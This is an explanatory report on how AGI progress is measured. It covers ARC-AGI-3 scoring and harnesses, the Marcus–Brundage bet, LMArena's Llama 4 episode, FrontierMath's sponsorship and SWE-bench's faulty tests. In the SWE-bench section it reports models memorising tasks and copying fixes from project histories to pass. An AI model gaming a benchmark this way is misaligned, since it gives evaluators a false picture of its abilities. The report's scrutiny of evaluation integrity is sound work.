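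The right summary depends on the decision it will inform. An employer who wants an AI to learn a job over several months should take the zero very seriously. A security agency worried about a cyberattack that takes an afternoon should not take comfort from it, because the attacker may never need the missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total, and the OECD's capability indicators also rate abilities separately.

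The average is also easier to inflate than the minimum. A developer can raise the average by working on whichever domain is easiest to improve, but can raise the minimum only by improving the weakest domain. The minimum is fragile, though, because the whole result may depend on one badly designed memory test.

Zeros are also a problem for Fourati's measure. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, which would be 0% without this substitution. He defends his measure by noting that GPT-5's score on it, 24%, is closer than the model's average score to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because percentages on unrelated scales can agree by chance.

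### The Metaculus questions

Checklists avoid the problem of averaging by requiring a system to pass every item, or a fixed number of them. They can also let someone other than the developer judge the result. Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and are scored on accuracy, has two long-running questions that use such checklists.

The easier question asks when a "weakly general" AI will be publicly announced. A single system must do four things:

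- pass a text-based Turing test of the type that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

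To count as the "first general AI system", a system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio, assemble a scale-model Ferrari from written instructions, and reach 90% accuracy on interview-level programming problems. It must also average 90% on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, and score at least 75% in each, so high scores in some subjects can't make up for a low score in another.

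Several of these criteria are out of date. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019, and leading models now score near the maximum on MMLU. The limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data made sense when researchers chose small training sets. But a developer that trains on much of the public internet would struggle to show that it had complied, so its model could answer every question correctly and still not qualify.

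The model Ferrari test is still demanding, but it has a different defect: it measures robotics, which Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out of their requirements for AGI. Since the last criterion to be met sets the date, a forecast for the "first general AI system" may be largely a forecast of progress in robotic dexterity.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published the terms of a bet on AI progress in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. The bet uses a checklist of ten tasks, none of which requires a robot. Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, later co-authored *A Definition of AGI*. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected rapid progress. He wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027.

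They describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring expertise and four as testing the limits of the most proficient humans. In the order of their list, these appear to be:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; answer searching questions about a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
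- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- **The most proficient humans:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks, so even if it can do all six of the easier ones, he needs two of the last four. If one of those is translating proofs, he still needs AI to produce a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery with little or no human involvement. Many definitions of AGI require far less, so Brundage could lose the bet even if most people agreed that AGI had arrived. Marcus and Brundage say only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

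If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. The bet therefore favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. In an early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance. Yet forecasts on the same page put the chance of AI managing the novel task before 2030 at 99%, and the proof task at 90%. The later deadline explains part of the gap, but achieving eight tasks is also much harder than achieving any one of them.

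A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome, and its members may consult anyone and take months to do so. They must judge whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources (the suggested figure is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort). A task can therefore count even if nobody has built a system for it. This protects Brundage from losing merely because a task has no commercial value, but it requires the panel to estimate abilities that no system has demonstrated.

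The terms also set a loose limit on combining achievements from different models. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is acceptable, and the judges will have to decide how much.

The proof task became more precise after discussion with mathematicians. The amended test requires the AI to translate every one of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A system that succeeded with 95% of such papers would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

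The bet has a year left to run. OpenAI's statement that Astra formalised the proposed Navier–Stokes proof is evidence about the proof task, but the task requires 20 papers from different fields, and this is a single proof chosen by the developer. The proposed solution might qualify as a discovery if it is correct, although a different model produced it.

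## ARC-AGI: a test of learning unfamiliar tasks

Levels, profiles and checklists record what an AI system can already do. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because it can also come from practice or built-in knowledge, and a developer can supply enormous amounts of both. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For example, if two students get the same mark in a French exam, one after a month of lessons and the other after ten years, the first learned faster.

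To measure this, Chollet released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, runs the benchmark and its two successors. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### From puzzles to games

An ARC-AGI-1 task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public task, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and in the second, every black area enclosed by the lines has turned yellow. General knowledge hardly helps, because the tasks involve only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and containment, and memorising solutions doesn't help much because each task has its own rule. People take about 30 seconds per ARC-AGI-1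 task. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the solver has to combine several rules, and people take about five minutes per task.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it in a special setup that allowed it to write code. Astra first wrote a program for navigating the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols move.

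Human players see a picture, but the models receive the grid as text. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), argues that the text format does not explain low scores. It cites a variant of one environment on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-built one, although the grid format was the same. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) takes the opposite view in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". If that is right, a low score may partly reflect trouble reading the grid rather than trouble learning the game.

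### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a system

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. ARC Prize calculates it in five steps:

1. Ten members of the public try each environment. For each level, ARC Prize ranks those who finished it by the number of actions they took and uses the median player as the baseline, h. If four or five people finished, this is the third-best.
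2. The AI system plays the same level, and ARC Prize counts its actions, a. It ends the attempt once the system has used five times as many actions as the human median.
3. A completed level scores S = min(1.15, h/a)². An unfinished level scores zero.
4. The environment score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the system completed.
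5. The total is the average over all environments.

(The paper's text gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but its formula squares the cap, which allows about 132%.)

Suppose an environment has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. An AI finishes the first two levels in 20 actions each and the next two in 40 each, then fails the last. Its level scores are 100%, 100%, 25%, 25% and 0%, so its environment score is

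(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 32%

The AI has solved four of the five levels but scored less than a third. Squaring is meant to penalise systems that try everything until something works, but it also means a system can solve a fair number of levels and still get a low score.

The score counts only actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. The foundation acknowledges in its paper that time, computing and risk are also resources, and describes counting only actions as an "opinionated decision". The choice matters because a system can use few actions and still cost far more than a person. Astra's 62.7% run cost about $26,000 for 55 environments, or roughly $475 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they solved.

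At launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans scored 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. The 100% means that at least two testers independently completed each environment; it is not the average person's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public environments. OpenAI had an interest in making the human baseline look lower, but the estimate is plausible because that baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level.

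ARC Prize also changed the scoring rule soon after launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original baseline was the second-best of the ten players, and systems got no extra credit for beating it. Under the more lenient rule in the April revision of the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.50% instead of 0.25%.

### Public and hidden environments

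ARC Prize divides the 135 environments into three sets. The 25 public ones let anyone see what the games are like. Another 55 are semi-private, and ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models. The remaining 55 are fully private and reserved for its prize competition.

The semi-private set carries a small risk of leaks because ARC Prize has to send the games to models running on the developers' own servers. The private set is safer, but only a few partners have access to it.

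ARC Prize leaves scores on the public games off its official leaderboard because those games are easier and anyone can prepare for them. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels. The best official score for GPT-5.6 on the semi-private set was 7.8%.

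Hidden tests don't stop a developer from training on similar tasks. A developer can have a model generate millions of ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly matched ARC's number codes to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This time the foundation made the hidden games deliberately different from the public ones. But it can't inspect developers' training data, so it can't be sure whether a model has trained on similar games.

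The foundation also takes money from companies whose models it tests. ARC Prize announced that five AI developers were sponsoring work on ARC-AGI-3 and that an independent academic panel would audit its verification process. An audit can catch a wrongly reported score, but it offers less protection against subtler pressure on the test's design.

### The scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved roughly 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, reports little improvement before 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 and joined the company's livestream to present the result. The model scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

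ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for AI models for just over a year. The best models scored about 3% in May 2025. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on 9 July 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 fell faster still. These are official scores on the semi-private set, without the special harness that ARC Prize later added for Astra:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
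| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Besides changing the scoring rule in April, ARC Prize changed its instructions to the models, as it noted in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Still, these small adjustments are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to over 60% in less than six months.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

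In July, before it released Astra, OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but the harness deleted the oldest part of this record once it grew too long. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two features it uses in its own products, which keep the reasoning and summarise long histories instead of cutting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

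In September, ARC Prize tested Astra on the same set of games with two different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model must decide what to write down and carry forward in visible notes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it can use features designed by OpenAI to keep its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
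|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures are the best results from each column, so they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap is 36 points rather than 37. The bottom row gives a more striking comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning effort set to none scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

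The Standard harness is meant to compare models from different companies under identical, minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers could also remember their thinking from a move earlier. Comparisons between Astra and its predecessors should use the Standard score. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although the two models had taken the test in different harnesses. In the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

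The adapter also marks a change in ARC Prize's position. ARC Prize had said in its paper that the official leaderboard would use no harness, because a future AGI would not need task-specific help. Allowing OpenAI's features is defensible, since they are general and OpenAI did not build them for these games. But a developer had publicly criticised the conditions, and about five weeks later the official results included a second figure far more favourable to that developer.

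OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. The announcement quoted the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His evidence was that Astra, using the adapter, had needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation had already said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

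### Did the warning work?

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Semafor reported the foundation's claim that the test would signal the arrival of true AGI. Chollet had told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI.

By that description, the signal appeared in the summer of 2026, when the Standard score rose by 55 points in the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 and Astra. Its meaning is much less clear, because the organisers declined to conclude that AGI had arrived, nobody had defined "rapid" with a number, and nobody had said which decision should follow.

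Rapid improvement was also likely whether or not AGI was close. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 had both risen quickly after a slow start, and each time the foundation had a harder test on which the same models did badly. Given this history, a planner should have expected ARC-AGI-3 scores to follow the same pattern under both continued progress and take-off. The likelihood ratio between those two scenarios was therefore probably modest, although the speed of the rise does count against a slowdown.

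The case for the benchmark as an indicator of specific abilities is stronger. The foundation credits ARC-AGI-1 with identifying the arrival of models that reason before they answer, and o3's result did come before coding agents became a commercial success in 2025. ARC-AGI-3 was less useful as an early signal. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it, the model had already, according to OpenAI, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem. The score would have badly misled anyone who took it as a sign that advanced AI was still far off.

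OpenAI advertised Astra's score, and ARC Prize responded by reporting scores from both harnesses and considering what to test next. It is unclear whether the score changed any government's or company's plans.

Since then the leading models have reached or nearly reached the maximum score. ARC Prize's results, as of 22 November, list Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. The list doesn't state the harness, and its figure for GPT-6 is the one from the adapter, so these scores shouldn't be compared with 62.7%. The test still separates weaker systems, such as xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the perfect score alongside users' complaints about the model's failures. These complaints are anecdotal, but they are consistent with the idea that mastering short, self-contained games doesn't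 guarantee reliability at work.

TBPN Digest (2026) reported in March that work on a fourth version of ARC-AGI had started and that a fifth was planned. After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). Its November results still cover only the first three versions, and the best models score above 95% on each.

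## How developers influence benchmark results: LMArena, FrontierMath and SWE-bench

ARC Prize published Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores from both harnesses, so readers could judge how much the harness contributed. Other kinds of influence are harder to see from outside. Meta advertised a model with an LMArena rating that belonged to a different version of it. OpenAI set a record on FrontierMath, a mathematics test whose questions it owned. Developers trained their models on public code that included the answers to SWE-bench, a popular programming test.

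### LMArena and Llama 4

LMArena is a website that ranks language models by popular vote. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Visitors keep asking new questions, so developers have no fixed list of answers to train on.

Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rank players in sports and online games. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, then

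P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

LMArena calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models with equal ratings should each win half of their contests against each other, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64%.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, advertised the Maverick model with an LMArena rating of 1417. His post, which Willison quotes, attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

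LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version gave consistently longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that LMArena also added the downloadable version to its ranking, where it placed about 32nd.

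Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. LMArena nevertheless said that Meta should have stated more clearly that it had tuned this version to human preferences.

### The best of 27

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) showed how much private testing could precede a published rating. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard in March alone. The total was 43 including LMArena's separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. LMArena did not require developers to publish the results of all these tests, so a developer could release its best performer without disclosing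 the others.

Testing many variants helps even if all of them are equally good, because each rating contains some luck. Suppose that 27 variants have the same true rating and that each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. For n variants, the expected rating of the apparent winner is

true rating + 10 × eₙ

where eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 draws this is about 2.0, so the best variant will look about 20 points better than it is.

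| Variants tested | Expected gain from luck alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

A rating error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of roughly ±20 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points. A model with a 20-point lead would win only 53% of the votes in a direct contest, but that lead can matter in a crowded ranking. In this test, four other models ranked between the two identical ones.

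Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private ratings. They disclose in the paper that most of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects much of the criticism. LMArena argues that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that every developer could use it, and that large companies test more models because they build more. It also objects that the ratings of the two identical models do not really differ, because their margins of error overlap. This is true, but it is also why publishing only the higher rating is misleading.

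The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation's result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replies that the gain depends on a spread of ratings that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily, and it puts the true effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That estimate is compatible with the table, because more votes make each rating more precise. With 3,000 votes, the error falls to roughly 6 points and the gain from 50 variants falls to about 14.

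LMArena is right that this kind of luck fades as more votes come in. A model's score has an error of 10 points after about 1,200 votes. If a developer picks its winner at that stage and 2,000 more people then vote on it, the 20-point bonus shrinks to 7 or 8 points, even if the early votes still count.

Fresh votes don't help when the variants really differ and voters prefer one for reasons that have little to do with capability. LMArena thinks it is good that private tests help developers find their best models. But the Llama 4 contests suggest that "best" can mean longer answers with more emoticons, an example of Goodhart's law. The rating of 1417 therefore measured the appeal of the model's style rather than progress toward AGI.

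Developers that test models often also receive more of the visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all LMArena data. In an experiment, they raised the share of LMArena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena counters that the experiment isn't reliable evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts with an AI judge.

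LMArena has since changed some of its rules. Under the 30 April 2026 version, Arena marks the rating of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. A developer that wants a public rating shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the rating if they differ, which would have addressed Meta's substitution.

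Developers can still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw any variant. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every result permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. By the calculation above, a limit of three would still leave 8 of the 20 points, so the request to publish every result is more important.

### FrontierMath

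FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had mathematicians write the problems and keeps nearly all of them unpublished, so they should not appear in training data collected from the internet. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had paid for it.

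According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50. Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a record FrontierMath score, in December 2024. Epoch then named OpenAI as its sponsor but did not yet explain who owned the problems or could see them.

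Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this arrangement. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a general impression that the questions and answers would stay fully private.

OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the material, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that this agreement was only verbal. Even a developer that kept such a promise could use the problems to compare versions of a model and release the one that scored best, which would raise the same problem as choosing the best of 27 versions.

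OpenAI also ran the o3 test itself, and Epoch's own results were different. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several possible reasons. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, or the results may differ because OpenAI used a set of 180 problems and Epoch used one of 290.

Epoch promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part in future projects. Its main remedy was to withhold some solutions from OpenAI, so that Epoch can check whether OpenAI's models do better on problems whose answers the company has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the results for one of these models, GPT-5.4 Pro. FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 are the original set, and Tier 4 is a later addition of about 50 research-level problems.

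| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch withholds the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Epoch withholds only 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3. By a rough calculation, the gap there would have to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant, so a developer could gain a smaller advantage without anyone noticing.

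FrontierMath also had a defect unrelated to OpenAI's access. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If each error made a problem impossible to answer correctly, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 58% on the old version. After the correction, scores rose for all the models, but their ranking stayed much the same, according to Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The old version was therefore better for comparing models than for measuring how much mathematics they could do.

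Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected ranking in June with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. In September OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" Tier 4 with 98%, or more exactly 97.6% (40 of the 41 unpublished problems). GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% on the old version of Tier 4 earlier in the year, so part of the rise to 98% comes from the corrections.

OpenAI's access probably explains very little of Astra's score. Anthropic has no access to the unpublished problems, and its model had come within ten points of Astra's result three months earlier. This comparison is more convincing than OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems, because it doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI.

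Epoch's next test gives sponsors much less opportunity for privileged access. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, in a form that the proof-checking software Lean can verify. Because nobody has solved the problems, no sponsor can have the solutions, and there is no answer key that could be wrong. Someone could still make a mistake when translating a problem into Lean.

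### SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix software bugs. It uses bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the fixes that human programmers wrote. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix. Its solution must pass a set of hidden tests, some of which check that the bug is fixed and others that the rest of the program still works.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers then routinely reported scores on it when announcing new models. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress.

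OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the set, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One test called a function by the name "get_annotation", which appeared nowhere in the task description, so a correct repair with any other name failed.
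- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited only tasks on which a model had struggled, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. It found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of all 500. A model that solved every other task but none of these would score about 84%, so the leading score of 80.9% was already close to the limit.

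GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning drew on information about the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the tasks. Each could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini reproduced details of the description and the fix when given only a task's identification number.

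OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Later in 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

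This time, some tests were too lenient and would accept an incomplete fix. The agents identified this as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. Apart from those tasks, another 23% to 25% of the benchmark is broken, mostly in ways that make it harder to pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit of the entire set, found a similar share of tasks, 15% to 24%, to be unsolvable.

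If about a quarter of the tasks can't be solved honestly, no model should score much above 75%. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models may have guessed some of the unstated requirements or remembered them from training. They may also have copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models found the solutions in the projects' records of past changes and copied them.

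OpenAI's role is awkward because it competes on the benchmarks it audited. It chose the 138 tasks by looking at where its own model failed, so it was more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too easy. A developer also benefits if people stop using a benchmark just as its own progress there slows. But the findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, which had vetted the 500 tasks itself and found that its own model had memorized answers. An outside audit broadly agreed about SWE-bench Pro, which makes the findings credible, but it would have been better if an organization without a competing model had done the first audit.

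### Four safeguards

Organisers and developers can protect a benchmark by holding back some of its items, having outsiders run the test, committing in advance to report every attempt, and disclosing who paid for it. Each safeguard would have prevented only some of what went wrong.

| Safeguard | LMArena: selective reporting | FrontierMath: privileged access | SWE-bench: contamination and faulty tests |
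|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | No | Yes, if the sponsor can't see them either | Contamination yes, faulty tests no |
| Outside runs | Only the substitution of one model for another | Only with held-out items | No |
| Commitment to report every attempt | Yes | No | No |
| Disclosure of funding | No | The secrecy, but not the access | No |

Held-out items would have helped SWE-bench the most, because its tasks came from public code. Sarma and colleagues recommend strict controls on who can see held-out items, and tests that add new questions every month. New questions matter even when the old ones are kept secret, because a developer can learn about hidden questions each time it runs a model on them.

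Outside runs can help check that a developer reported its score honestly and tested the model it sells, but they can't show that the score is meaningful. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reports reproducing OpenAI's result for GPT-5.4, but the benchmark still contained the broken tasks.

A commitment to report every attempt works best when the organiser can enforce it. LMArena could do so easily because every private test runs on its website. When anyone can download a benchmark, a developer can test 100 versions itself and report only one, and nobody else would know.

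Disclosure takes almost no effort, and it would have let the FrontierMath contributors decide whether to write problems for OpenAI. Readers could also have treated the o3 record with more caution from the first day. But OpenAI would still have had the same solutions.

Faulty questions and tests, by contrast, need to be checked. Secrecy makes this harder because outsiders can't point out mistakes in problems they have never seen. FrontierMath's errors remained for about a year and a half. Both Epoch and OpenAI used AI systems to help find the faults, so such audits should become cheaper. Sarma and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to fund evaluation outside the companies that develop the models. Epoch's audit shows that an outside organisation can do this work, although OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

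## METR's time horizon: the length of task an AI can complete

Percentage scores, such as those on FrontierMath and SWE-bench, saturate and can't be compared across tests. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI systems, instead reports a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured in the hours a skilled human would need. Hours are easy to understand, and METR's chart of rising horizons has become one of the best known in AI. The scenario AI 2027 draws on METR's trend, and some government scenarios for 2030 describe future systems by their time horizons.

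### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a faulty input file for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. METR arrives at a time horizon in four steps:

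1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length.
2. The AI model, running in a harness, attempts each task several times (about eight in the original study). Each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
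3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
4. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S shape from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results. The horizon at any other success rate p is then

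h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the bracket equals 1/4. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the curve is flatter, with a β of 0.6, it is a tenth.

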